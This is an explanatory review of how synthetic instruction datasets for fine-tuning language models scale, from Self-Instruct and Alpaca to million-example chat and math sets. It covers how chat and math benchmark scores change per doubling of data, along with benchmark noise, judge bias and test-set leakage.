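# Scaling synthetic instruction data: how far the gains go and where they flatten on hard reasoning tasks

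## What is synthetic instruction data, and what does its scaling curve show?

Synthetic instruction data are training examples for a language model, each pairing a request with an answer, where a language model wrote one or both. Developers use them to turn a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into one that follows instructions and solves problems. These datasets have grown from about fifty thousand examples in early 2023 to tens of millions. To measure how much the extra examples help, researchers usually plot a data scaling curve. They train the same base model on increasing amounts of data, test each resulting model on the same benchmark, and plot the score against the amount of data.

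### How a model learns from written answers

Pretraining teaches a base model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) of almost any text, but that alone does not make the model useful. When Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) gave instructions to the original GPT-3 in *Self-Instruct*, it mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text and ran on without stopping.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the same kind of training on a narrower diet of example answers. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, write the quantity to minimise as

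$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\right]$$

Here *x* is the request, *y* is the example answer, θ is the model's weights, and π is the probability the model gives to the answer's next token, given the request and the answer so far. A token given probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the total, and one given 0.9 adds 0.11. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this total, usually over several epochs (full passes through the dataset). The formula doesn't measure whether the answer is right, so the student (the model being trained) learns to reproduce the answers of the teacher (the model that wrote them), including any mistakes.

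### From 175 tasks to 33 million examples

Researchers began using models to write instruction data because human writers are expensive and, as Wang and colleagues noted, tend to come up with the same familiar tasks. Wang's team started with 175 tasks they wrote by hand. At each step they showed GPT-3 eight instructions, six from the hand-written tasks and two from its earlier output, and prompted it for new ones. GPT-3 then wrote an input and an output for each, and a filter removed instructions worded too much like an existing one. This produced 52,445 instructions. In a sample of 200, an expert accepted 92 percent of the instructions as valid tasks but only 58 percent of the outputs as correct. Training GPT-3 on this data still raised its score on unseen language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, on a measure of overlap with reference answers.

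In that experiment GPT-3 was both teacher and student. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) used a different model for each role. It reused the 175 seed tasks, had a stronger OpenAI model (text-davinci-003) write 52,000 examples for under $500, and trained Meta's much smaller LLaMA 7B on them. In a blind comparison, the resulting model beat its teacher 90 times and lost 89 times, though the test was small and the judges were five of the students who had built the model.

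By 2025, datasets of a million examples were common. In *From REAL to SYNTHETIC*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared their million-example set, SynthQuestions, with two sets of ten million, GenQA and MAmmoTH2. NVIDIA's *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) lists 33,011,757 synthetic examples, a little over nine doublings of Alpaca's size. Its smaller successor, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), was trained on more than 18 million.

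These totals are easy to misread. Two thirds of the Llama-Nemotron examples are math, and only about 3.9 million of the 33 million are marked as containing a reasoning trace, the long written-out solution that comes before a final answer. The chat portion has 39,792 examples, fewer than Alpaca had. Several examples can also share the same problem. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built the 2.2 million examples in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* from roughly 383,000 unique prompts by collecting several responses per prompt.

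### Which part is synthetic?

A model can write the question, the final answer or the reasoning trace, and datasets combine these in different ways. For the coding data in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA took problems from competition sites such as Codeforces and AtCoder and used the open model GPT-OSS-120B to write about 3.5 million reasoning traces for them, so only the solutions are synthetic. Nemotron 3 Ultra's data for conversational tool use are entirely synthetic, including the user and the environment.

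SynthQuestions falls between the two. Zhu and colleagues start from a real web page, prompt a Llama model to imagine who might be reading it and why, and then have it write the question that person would ask.

The final answer in a training example can come from a different source than the reasoning trace. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) treats each example as a query, an answer and a trace, and only the trace has to come from the teacher. When science questions had no textbook answer, the Llama-Nemotron team sampled several solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and took the majority answer as correct, so those reference answers also came from a model and may be wrong.

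Traces matter separately from the answers they lead to. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, note that a trace also passes on the teacher's way of breaking up a problem, its formatting and where it tends to stop. *It's All Training* (2026) isolates the effect by retraining a 600-million-parameter model with every trace removed and the questions and answers unchanged. Accuracy fell from 24.3 to 22.0 percent on open-ended questions, but only from 42.2 to 41.8 percent on multiple-choice questions. The experiment used pretraining on synthetic text rather than SFT, so it is only suggestive here, but it shows that whether an ingredient appears to matter can depend on the benchmark.

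### The benchmarks

| Benchmark | What it asks | How it is scored |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Everyday chat requests | A GPT-4 model picks the better of two answers |
| Arena-Hard | More demanding chat requests | The same kind of pairwise judging |
| GSM8K | 1,319 grade-school word problems | Final answer |
| MATH | High-school competition problems; MATH500 is a 500-question subset | Final answer |
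| AIME | American Invitational Mathematics Examination, two papers of 15 questions a year | Whole-number answer |
| HMMT | Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, generally harder for models than AIME | Final answer |
| GPQA | Graduate-level physics, chemistry and biology | Multiple choice |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming-contest problems with known dates | Tests run on the program |

The chat scores are win rates against a fixed baseline's answers, so they measure a judge's preference and aren't checked against an answer key. AlpacaEval also has a length-controlled version because these judges tend to favour long answers. LiveCodeBench and AIME problems published after the training data were collected cannot have leaked into that data.

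Reasoning models give different answers on different attempts, so papers report one of two summaries. Avg@n is the average accuracy over n attempts per question. Pass@n is the share of questions that the model solves at least once in n attempts. A question solved in two of eight attempts adds 0.25 to the avg@8 tally and 1 to the pass@8 tally. The gap can be large. The model in *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) scores 27.9 on AIME 2024 by pass@1 and 56.7 by pass@8. Pass@n also rises as n grows, even if the model stays the same.

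### Three shapes of curve

The scores below are invented. All three imaginary students start at 30 points with 10,000 examples, and each row doubles the data.

| Examples | Logarithmic growth | Power law | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 20,000 | 35 | 44 | 40 |
| 40,000 | 40 | 55 | 48 |
| 80,000 | 45 | 64 | 50 |
| 160,000 | 50 | 71 | 50 |
| 320,000 | 55 | 77 | 50 |
| 640,000 | 60 | 82 | 50 |

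Under logarithmic growth, each doubling adds the same number of points, here five. Under a power law, each doubling removes the same *fraction* of the remaining error, here a fifth, so the gains shrink (14 points, then 11, then 9). On a true plateau, further doublings add nothing.

On an ordinary axis 64 centimetres wide, with one centimetre for every 10,000 examples, the first doubling in the logarithmic column takes up one centimetre and the last takes up 32, yet each raises the line by five points. By the end the line is 32 times less steep than at the start, and most people would call it flat. On a logarithmic axis, where every doubling gets the same width, it is straight. The fall in return per example should matter to someone paying for data by the example, but the constant return per doubling bears more directly on whether the student has stopped learning.

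The imaginary student's score can't grow logarithmically forever. It would reach 100 points after 14 doublings, at about 164 million examples, so the line has to flatten before then.

A power law and a plateau are harder to tell apart than the table suggests, because a power law may level off at a limit well below 100. If the limit is 50 and each doubling of the data halves the distance to it, scores starting at 30 would then run 40, 45, 47.5, 48.8, 49.4, 49.7. With any measurement noise, the end of that series would be indistinguishable from a plateau, which is one reason researchers fit formulas such as the rectified scaling law instead of judging the curve by eye.

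In *Self-Instruct*, gains for the same model trained on the same data flattened at different points on two evaluations. When human judges rated answers to 252 practical requests, improvement almost stopped after 16,000 instructions. On a benchmark of conventional language tasks, it leveled off after a few hundred. Wang and colleagues then had a stronger model rewrite the outputs but not the questions, and the retrained GPT-3 did 10 percent better in the human evaluation. The model's size was therefore not what had held its score down.

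### When the benchmark is nearly full

A benchmark can't show much improvement once a model answers nearly all of its questions correctly. Liu and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model before and after a round of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and earns a reward when a checker accepts its answer. Its score rose only from 94.1 to 95.3 on MATH500, but from 48.4 to 64.8 on AIME 2025 and from 31.1 to 42.9 on HMMT.

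The results look less contradictory when compared by remaining errors. The second model made about a fifth fewer errors on MATH500 and about a third fewer on AIME 2025. A gain of 1.2 points near the top of a scale can reflect a lot of learning, though on MATH500 it amounts to only six of the 500 questions.

Scores on chat benchmarks can also approach the maximum. The 8-billion-parameter student that Zhu and colleagues trained on SynthQuestions won 15.4 percent of its Arena-Hard comparisons. The 49-billion-parameter model in *Llama-Nemotron* reached 88.3 percent after further training on preferences, leaving less than 12 points to gain.

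### When the benchmark is too small

AIME is hard enough to leave room for improvement, but it has only 30 questions a year, so each question is worth 3.3 points. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models 20 times each on small math benchmarks, changing only the random seed, and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) shows single runs of one 70-billion-parameter model scoring anywhere from 30 to 70 percent on AIME 2025. With this much variation, a scaling curve with one run per point could rise or flatten by chance.

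The standard remedy is to average over many attempts. Hochlehnert and colleagues advise at least ten runs. Liu and colleagues report that on AIME 2024 the standard deviation falls from 1.8 points with 16 attempts per question to 1.2 with 32 and 0.7 with 64, roughly in line with the rule that noise shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts.

This deals with only part of the uncertainty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions on a test as a sample from all the questions that the examiners might have set. For n questions with K attempts each, the variance of the average score is then

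$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right)$$

where *x* is the model's true success rate on a question and σ² is the variance between its attempts at that question. More attempts shrink the second term and do nothing to the first. In Miller's worked example the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes Var(*x*) 1/12 and the average σ² 1/6. Putting in AIME's 30 questions gives the following standard errors, in points:

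| Attempts per question | From the attempts alone | Reported by Liu and colleagues | Including the choice of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | – | 9.1 |
| 16 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 5.6 |
| 32 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 5.4 |
| 64 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| Unlimited | 0 | – | 5.3 |

The simple model comes close to the reported spreads. It also implies that an AIME score averaged over 64 attempts, though reproducible to within about a point, has a 95 percent interval of about ten points either way as a measure of skill at *this kind of problem*. The true interval may be even wider, because a real model may solve some questions nearly always and others nearly never, which makes the first term bigger. Reducing the standard error to one point would take about 860 questions, or about 29 years of AIME papers. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), which tests models on images and video, likewise notes that its own repeated runs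 hold the questions fixed and so leave out the dominant source of uncertainty.

Scaling curves are somewhat more reliable than isolated scores because every model on a curve answers the same questions, so an unusually easy test raises all their scores. Miller therefore recommends comparing two models question by question. If two models each have a standard error of 5.4 points and we treat their scores as independent, the difference between them has a standard error of 7.6 points. If their scores on individual questions have a correlation of 0.9, that falls to 2.4 points, and a gain of five points per doubling starts to be detectable. At a correlation of 0.5 it is still 5.4 points, and the gain would be too small to distinguish from noise. On GSM8K, a single model scoring 75 percent has a standard error of only about 1.2 points, even without pairing or repeated attempts.

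Training is another source of noise, and repeated testing can't reduce it. *Projected Distillation* (2026) distinguishes the evaluation seed, which changes the attempts a finished model makes, from the training seed, which produces a different model. Averaging over evaluation seeds doesn't show how a second training run would have scored. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) reports five training runs per method for a 1.5-billion-parameter student. Scores varied across runs by about half a point on GSM8K, while on AIME 2024 the variation was as large as the improvements the experiment was designed to detect.

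## Do chat scores keep rising as synthetic instructions grow to a million and beyond?

Ji, Deng and colleagues (2023) plotted some of the first data scaling curves for chat within weeks of Alpaca's release, in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction Data Scaling on Large Language Models*. They used Alpaca's method to have ChatGPT write requests and answers in Chinese. They then trained four copies of Bloomz-7B1-mt, a multilingual model with 7.1 billion parameters, on 200,000, 600,000, 1 million and 2 million of these examples. ChatGPT graded the four models' answers to about 2,200 test requests.

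According to the abstract, open-ended generation kept improving with more data while math and code stayed nearly flat. The results by type of request are less tidy:

| Type of request | From 200,000 to 2 million examples |
|---|---|
| Extraction, classification, summarization, question answering | Kept improving |
| Writing emails and articles | Improved up to 1 million, then flat |
| Rewriting | Good by 600,000 |
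| Translation | Already good at 200,000 |
| Brainstorming | Best at 200,000 |
| Math, code, step-by-step reasoning | Improved up to 1 million, then stalled at a low level |

Ji and colleagues suggested that math and code stalled either because ChatGPT's answers to such problems may have contained too many errors or because a 7-billion-parameter model may have been too small to learn to reason. They trained only one size of model, so they couldn't tell which. ChatGPT also both wrote the training answers and scored the model's output, and they suspected that it scored brainstorming generously because such answers have no clear standard.

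Song, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics of Instruction Tuning*, did vary the size, training Chinese versions of LLaMA with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters. Their main dataset wasn't synthetic: annotators checked more than 40,000 examples covering ten abilities. Code generation, biology and history improved with both more data and larger models. Creative writing improved quickly and then leveled off, while ethics and role-play barely responded to either. To compare the abilities, they fitted the accuracy on each ability *i* as a straight line against the logarithm of the model size *N*:

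$$\mathrm{ACC}_i = \alpha_i \log N + \text{constant}$$

The slope for model size was steepest for abilities that were hard to model and gained little from training on other abilities. The slope for the amount of data was steepest for abilities whose training examples most improved the other abilities.

The creative-writing plateau calls for some caution. A model passed a test item if it gave the reference text a higher probability than deliberately corrupted versions of it, so the test didn't grade anything the model wrote.

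Song and colleagues also trained on up to 41,000 of Alpaca's instructions with answers by GPT-4, and average scores stopped improving consistently after about 2,560 examples. This comparison favors the human-checked data, which came from the same sources as the test questions. But adding too much synthetic data also lowered scores on an outside test, a collection of exam questions called AGIEval. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the 40,000 human-checked examples scored 38.9. Adding 2,560 synthetic examples raised its score to 39.9, but adding all 41,000 lowered it to 34.4.

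### How SynthQuestions turns web pages into requests

Both studies used instructions that a model had generated from a small set of seed tasks. SynthQuestions, the million-example set from 2025, instead starts from web pages, which are almost unlimited in supply.

Zhu and colleagues first collected examples of good requests. They gathered 1.92 million conversations from seven public datasets and removed incomplete ones and near-duplicates, leaving 690,000. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model checked each request against seven criteria, including specificity, complexity and technical accuracy, and about 29,000 met all seven. For each of these, the team searched the web for the request's key concepts and took the top result. To complete each example, the Llama model generated a description of a person who might have been reading that page and a reason for that person to make the request.

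In the second stage, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model works in the other direction, turning a new page into a request by following some of the worked examples. Given a page about a genetic test for thyroid samples, it wrote a request from a fictional medical researcher who is developing a diagnostic tool for thyroid cancer and asks how to avoid the false negatives of existing needle tests. Most pages came from FineWeb, a filtered collection of web text, and Zhu's team added documents on math and code.

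They scored the new requests on the same seven criteria and discarded those that met fewer than three, which was under 1 percent. To reach the final million, they sorted the rest by topic and kept the highest-scoring requests in each. The criteria come from Arena-Hard, one of the two main chat benchmarks, so the dataset leans toward the kind of request that benchmark uses.

The pages and imagined readers seem to matter. When Zhu's team had the larger Llama model write 100,000 requests directly from sample requests, with no page, person or motive, the student's AlpacaEval score fell from 15.6 to just under 11.

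### About one point per doubling

Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA-3-8B on random subsets of the data, starting at 100,000 examples and doubling from there. They report that its AlpacaEval 2.0 score rose consistently. The model scored 15.63 with 100,000 examples. With the full million, it scored 18.87 after correction for answer length and 19.15 without it. They don't specify whether the 15.63 is corrected for length, but the gain is about one point per doubling either way, since a tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings.

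That rise is slow and noisy. The reported standard error for the final score is 1.15 points, so a single doubling could easily produce no visible gain. The whole tenfold increase added roughly two standard errors, if we treat the two scores as independent and equally noisy. The comparison is somewhat firmer than that because the students answered the same questions.

The results for a second base model, Qwen2.5-7B, are weaker:

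| Examples | Length-controlled score | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 17.25 | 16.03 |
| 200,000 | 17.89 | 14.64 |
| 400,000 | 18.19 | 16.04 |

The length-controlled scores rise by less than one point over two doublings, and the raw win rate ends where it began. Zhu and colleagues read this as the same upward trend, but a plateau would fit these numbers equally well.

The team tested no more than a million examples. If LLaMA-3-8B kept gaining a point per doubling, it would need about 18 million examples to match the 22.92 scored by Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Meta trained that model on more than ten million examples and also used preference training. Preference training raised the Arena-Hard score of the model trained on SynthQuestions from 15.4 to 24.8.

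The same tenfold increase in data raised the student's GSM8K score from 58.3 to 70.5, a much larger gain than on chat. AlpacaEval is also a poor measure of what the student has learned about math. When Zhu's team left out the requests based on math and code documents and kept the total at 100,000, AlpacaEval fell only from 15.63 to 15.50, but GSM8K fell by eight points.

### Ten million examples can score below thirty thousand

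The height of the data scaling curve varies between datasets by far more than a few doublings of the data could add. The table compares students that all started from LLaMA-3-8B. The figures for OpenHermes, Magpie and Infinity Instruct Subject are from Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instructions through Data Synthesizing*, and the rest are from Zhu and colleagues.

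| Training set | Examples | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenQA | 10 million | 9.05 | 3.0 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 1 million | 12.9 | 8.2 |
| MAmmoTH2 | 10 million | 18.5 | 16.6 |
| SynthQuestions | 1 million | 18.87 | 15.4 |
| Magpie | 300,000 | 22.7 | 14.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct (official) | over 10 million | 22.9 | 20.6 |
| Infinity Instruct Subject | 1.46 million | 36.2 | 35.3 |

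Zhu and colleagues list OpenHermes 2.5 at 9.94 and 4.4. Du and colleagues give almost exactly those scores for the first OpenHermes, a set of 243,000 examples, so Zhu's team probably mixed up the two versions. SynthQuestions came first among the open datasets on AlpacaEval because Zhu's team left Magpie out of the comparison.

GenQA has ten times as many examples as SynthQuestions, but the model trained on it scores half as high. *GenQA* (2024) describes how a model wrote the set from a handful of prompts, without any human questions, and claims that such data can match expensive human labeling. On these chat benchmarks, it falls far short of that. The table doesn't show whether GenQA's scores have flattened, though. The trained model might have scored 5 with a million examples and still be improving as the set grows. MAmmoTH2's result is also hard to interpret, because its developers trained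 the model further on separate math and code data.

Much smaller sets can do better than any of the ten-million-example ones. In *PiKa*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 30,000 difficult requests in the role of experts such as engineers and doctors. GPT-4o wrote several answers to each, and a reward model (a model that predicts which answers people will prefer) picked the best. LLaMA-3-8B trained on this set scored 32.8 on AlpacaEval. Yin's team used a judge that gave higher scores (28.4 instead of 22.9 for the official Llama model), but their model beat the official one too.

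The student scored 31.0 with 10,000 of these examples. Tripling the data added 1.8 points, or about 1.1 per doubling, which is close to the gain per doubling with SynthQuestions, though at much higher scores. The raw win rate hardly changed (30.3 to 30.6).

The difficulty of the requests made a bigger difference. Yin and colleagues compared sets of 10,000 requests that GPT-4o had rated for difficulty on a ten-point scale. An average rating of 2.9 gave a score of 21.9, a rating of 3.6 gave 24.4, and a rating of 7.4 gave 31.0. At one point per doubling of data, the gain from the easiest to the hardest of these sets equals about nine doublings. Difficulty can't be the only cause, though, because a set that GPT-4o wrote without the expert roles had a rating of 3.1 and gave a score of only 13.8.

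More examples can make a chat model worse. *The Harder The Better* (2025) reports that models trained on a random 2,600 of Alpaca's 52,000 examples beat models trained on all of them, at every model size tested. One plausible reason is that Alpaca's examples are very short (Zhu and colleagues report an average of 74 tokens per turn, against 802 in SynthQuestions), so training on more of them may teach a capable base model to give terse answers.

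### Coverage and depth

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence has used some of the largest public instruction collections to study what kinds of examples developers should add. In *Infinity Instruct*, Li, Du and colleagues (2025) pooled 116 million instructions and built two training sets from them. The "foundational" set has 7.4 million examples, mainly on knowledge, math and code. The chat set has 1.5 million, which models produced by making existing requests harder and by adding examples of the kinds that other models answered badly.

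Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on increasing amounts of this data and report that scores rose continuously on both chat and foundational tests. They built the smaller subsets from the examples that a reward model had scored highest within each topic, so the examples added later had lower scores. This makes the continued rise more convincing than it would be with random subsets.

A separate experiment, with earlier versions of the two sets and Mistral-7B as the student, shows what the count leaves out:

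| Training data | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average on foundational tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million foundational examples | 16.0 | 54.4 |
| 300,000 chat examples | 23.8 | 43.9 |
| Both, mixed together | 22.3 | 50.9 |
| Foundational first, then chat | 25.5 | 52.0 |

With a tenth as much data, the student scored almost eight points higher on chat and about ten points lower on everything else. Training it on three million other examples before the chat examples raised its chat score by only 1.7 points over training on the chat examples alone.

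Du and colleagues, from the same institute, tried to separate the effect of content from that of quantity by building sets of exactly 20,000 examples. To measure coverage, they arranged the instructions by meaning on a two-dimensional map, divided it into a 200-by-200 grid, and took the logarithm of the number of occupied squares. They measured depth by combining the number of skills an instruction requires with how badly the base model predicts the answer. Scores on both chat benchmarks rose with coverage and depth, and coverage seemed to matter more at this size.

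Selecting better examples from existing data raised scores only slightly. A student model trained on 50,000 random examples from a pool of public instructions scored 4.5 on AlpacaEval, and one trained on 50,000 carefully selected examples scored 6.4. The score reached 36.2 with 1.46 million new examples that a stronger model wrote from the selected ones. The new set is also larger, but scores rise slowly with size elsewhere, so most of the gain probably comes from the new requests and answers.

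### What does a rising chat score measure?

Chat scores depend on which model is the judge, because they reflect that model's preferences. Yin and colleagues had three judges assess the same three models, all built on LLaMA-3-8B. Each cell below gives the length-controlled score, followed by the raw win rate.

| Judge | Official Llama | Magpie-Pro | PiKa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.4 / 27.9 | 24.1 / 28.6 | 32.8 / 30.6 |
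| GPT-4.1-mini | 25.4 / 25.5 | 20.2 / 28.5 | 29.0 / 27.6 |
| GPT-5 | 16.0 / 16.6 | 9.5 / 14.6 | 19.3 / 19.0 |

Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the judge lowers the official model's score by 12 points, several times the entire gain on the SynthQuestions curve. Scores from different judges therefore can't be meaningfully combined into one curve. After length correction, the ranking is the same under all three judges, with PiKa first, the official model second and Magpie-Pro third. By raw win rate, the order differs for each judge.

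Answer length explains much of this. Magpie-Pro loses four to nine points under the length correction because its student's answers win partly by being long. As a student trains on more long examples, it can learn to write longer answers, and its raw win rate will then rise whether or not the answers improve. The correction adjusts for length, but not for a judge's preference for a certain tone or layout. Some benchmarks offer a broader "style control" that also adjusts for formatting, but developers don't always use it. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports Arena-Hard 2.0 results without it so that they can be compared with other developers' published numbers.

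The judge may also give higher scores to writing like its own. GPT-4o both wrote the PiKa data and was the main judge of the resulting model, and ChatGPT had filled both roles for Ji's team. PiKa also led when GPT-5 and GPT-4.1-mini were the judges, which makes this bias a less likely explanation for its success, but all three judges are OpenAI models and may share preferences.

Leaked test questions could also raise scores. Du and colleagues found that many public instruction sets include questions from AlpacaEval and from MT-Bench, another chat benchmark. Larger sets are more likely to include them, so scores could rise with size for this reason alone. Du's and Zhu's teams both removed instructions that resembled the benchmark questions.

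Even in a fair comparison, a higher chat score may not mean a more capable model. PiKa's student beats the official Llama model on both chat benchmarks but solves only 52.8 percent of GSM8K, against 71.7 percent for the official model. Yin and colleagues attribute the gap to the small amount of math in their data.

The chat benchmarks test different things. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) sorted the questions by type and found that AlpacaEval has more open-ended requests, while Arena-Hard leans toward coding and math. In Arena-Hard 2.0, 500 of the 750 questions are about software engineering or mathematics. A student model could therefore plateau on AlpacaEval while still improving on Arena-Hard, or the reverse.

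### Curves from 2026

The 2026 experiments closest to chat use much smaller datasets or a different kind of training. *Optimsyn* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model improved up to about 25,000 to 30,000 synthetic examples on most tests of general and medical knowledge, then leveled off or slipped slightly at 40,000. A 14-billion-parameter model was still improving at 40,000 on most of these tests. This is only weak evidence that smaller models stop improving sooner, because going from 30,000 to 40,000 examples is less than half a doubling, and even a model whose scores rise steadily with the logarithm of dataset size would gain very little over that range.

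*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found, by contrast, that the benefit of more data depended on the dataset and hardly at all on model size. Tripling the data from 5,000 to 15,000 examples cut the student's prediction error on held-out answers (the SFT loss) by about 20 percent on a leasing dataset and 8 percent on a security one. These reductions were nearly the same for Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. However, a lower loss doesn't guarantee that a judge will prefer the answers.

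*EvolveScaler* (2026) trains a student model with reinforcement learning and tests it on instruction-following and the use of long documents. The student's average over eight benchmarks rose from 33.2 before training to 35.6 after 200 synthetic examples, 37.5 after 2,000 and 38.4 after 6,000. It gained about 0.6 points per doubling of the data in both of the last two steps, so the curve is still logarithmic at 6,000 examples. The last gain is smaller because the data only tripled, after growing tenfold in the step before.

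Of these projects, only *FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) goes far beyond a million instructions, and it uses them in place of ordinary pretraining data, not for fine-tuning afterward. The researchers turned web documents into more than a billion requests and answers by fitting them to templates from real users' questions. Most of each answer is text copied from the document. They trained 1.8-billion-parameter models from scratch only on this data. On AlpacaEval's head-to-head test, the judge preferred these models to ones trained on the original documents 73.6 percent of the time with 23 billion training tokens, and 63.6 percent with 300 billion. The two experiments used different documents and different numbers of epochs, so the smaller margin doesn't show that the advantage fades with scale.

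The number of different templates in use rose with roughly the 0.24 power of the number of documents, so doubling the documents added only about 18 percent more kinds of request.

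## Did millions of short worked solutions keep raising math scores?

Until 2025, when long reasoning traces became standard, a synthetic math example was usually a problem followed by a short worked solution, typically a few hundred tokens long. In 2023 and 2024, several teams scaled these datasets from a few thousand examples into the millions. In most cases, math scores were still rising at the largest size they tested.

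### Grade-school problems, from 7,473 to 12 million

GSM8K has 7,473 training problems written by people. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA and LLaMA-2 models on portions of that set, from 1/32 to the full set. Accuracy rose by about the same amount each time the data doubled, and stronger base models gained less.

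To get more data without new problems, Yuan's team had each fine-tuned model attempt every training problem 100 times and kept the correct solutions that used different equations. Training on these solutions raised LLaMA-2 7B's score from 41.6 to 47.5 percent. But 100 attempts gave only about five distinct solutions per problem, and each doubling of attempts helped less than the one before. LLaMA 33B produced fewer than three per problem and didn't improve.

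Li, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *MuggleMath*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write new problems by altering the old ones, for instance by changing the numbers, adding a condition or combining several concepts. Between 13,000 and 97,000 examples, the accuracy of LLaMA-2 7B followed a logarithmic curve:

$$\text{accuracy} = 9.8 \ln x + 21.3$$

Here *x* is the number of examples in thousands. Each doubling of the examples adds 9.8 × ln 2, or 6.8 points. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the gain was 5.3 points. Yuan's team had estimated gains of 6.6 and 5.5 points per doubling for human-written problems, so the synthetic problems were about as useful. The formula predicted 67.0 percent at 104,000 examples, and the model scored 66.7. Extended further, the formula would reach 100 percent at about 3 million examples.

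Liu, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *TinyGSM*, went past that size and found that the gains shrank. GPT-3.5 wrote 12.3 million variants of the GSM8K problems, with solutions as short Python programs. Training on them raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 44.6 to 68.2 percent. Going from one third of the data to two thirds improved accuracy by about 10 percent, but adding the last third brought only a marginal gain. If each doubling of the data had kept giving the same improvement, the last third, a little over half a doubling, would have added about 6 percent.

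The bend seems to come before the limit of what such a small model can solve. Given 32 attempts at each problem, the model solved 94 percent of them at least once. When Liu's team trained a second model of the same size to pick the best of 48 answers, the pair scored 81.5 percent, above GPT-3.5's 77.4 percent.

### MathScale: new combinations of old concepts

Li, Yuan and colleagues found that adding more variants of grade-school problems barely changed scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. As they added synthetic data for MATH itself, scores followed a "segmented" logarithmic curve, whose slope changes partway.

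In *MathScale*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid rewriting existing questions. They started with about 20,000 seed questions, from elementary school to college level, and had GPT-3.5 list the topics and specific "knowledge points" that each one tests. This gave 2,018 topics and 8,892 knowledge points. They then built a graph linking concepts that appear in the same seed question.

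To compose a new question, a program takes a random walk through the graph. It starts at a topic, moves one or two steps to related topics, steps to a knowledge point, and then takes up to four more steps to others. The chance of each step is roughly proportional to the number of seed questions that the two concepts share, so common pairings come up more often. GPT-3.5 then wrote a question that needed the whole combination, along with a solution. Two million walks gave two million examples. (SynthLLM, a later dataset, also recombines concepts, but takes them from web documents.)

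LLaMA-2 7B improved nearly logarithmically with the number of training examples, up to 2 million, on all ten test sets that Tang's team used. It ended at 66.3 percent on GSM8K and 31.1 percent on MATH. Mistral 7B, a stronger base model, reached 74.8 and 35.2 percent with the same data, close to the 74.1 and 37.8 percent scored by the teacher model, GPT-3.5.

### Xwin-Math: a curve that steepens

For the Xwin-Math models, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Common 7B Language Models Already Possess Strong Math Capabilities*, used a simpler recipe and a better teacher. They showed GPT-4 Turbo one training question, asked for a brand-new one, had it check the question by trying to solve it, and then had it write the final solution. They made separate sets for the two benchmarks, with up to 960,000 examples for GSM8K and 480,000 for MATH. These are the scores for LLaMA-2 7B:

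| Synthetic examples | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| 940 | 25.9 | 3.9 |
| 1,880 | 31.9 | 4.9 |
| 3,750 | 42.2 | 6.0 |
| 7,500 | 49.5 | 7.9 |
| 480,000 | – | 40.6 |
| 960,000 | 82.6 | – |

Li and Wang's team reported no clear saturation on either benchmark, but the gain from each doubling of the data shrank on GSM8K and grew on MATH. On GSM8K the model gained about 8 points per doubling up to 7,500 examples and 4.7 after that. On MATH it gained 1.3 points per doubling at first and then about 5.5. Someone who stopped at 7,500 examples could easily have concluded that more data hardly helps on MATH.

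The team's model of multi-step problems suggests why hard problems improve later. If a solution needs *s* steps and the student gets each one right with the same probability, then

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{final}} = \text{Acc}_{\text{step}}^{\,s}$$

They estimated the accuracy per step from the GSM8K results. The last two columns below show the formula's results for a short problem and a long one.

| Examples | Accuracy per step | Two-step problem | Eight-step problem |
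|---|---|---|---|
| 7,500 | 78.9 | 62 | 15 |
| 120,000 | 89.7 | 80 | 42 |
| 960,000 | 94.2 | 89 | 62 |

The last three doublings add 8 or 9 points on the short problem and 20 on the long one. But when Li and Wang's team fitted the formula to shorter problems, accuracy on the longest ones was lower than predicted. They suspected that long solutions were too rare in the training data. When they sampled those more often, accuracy rose noticeably on the harder problems and stayed about the same on the easier ones.

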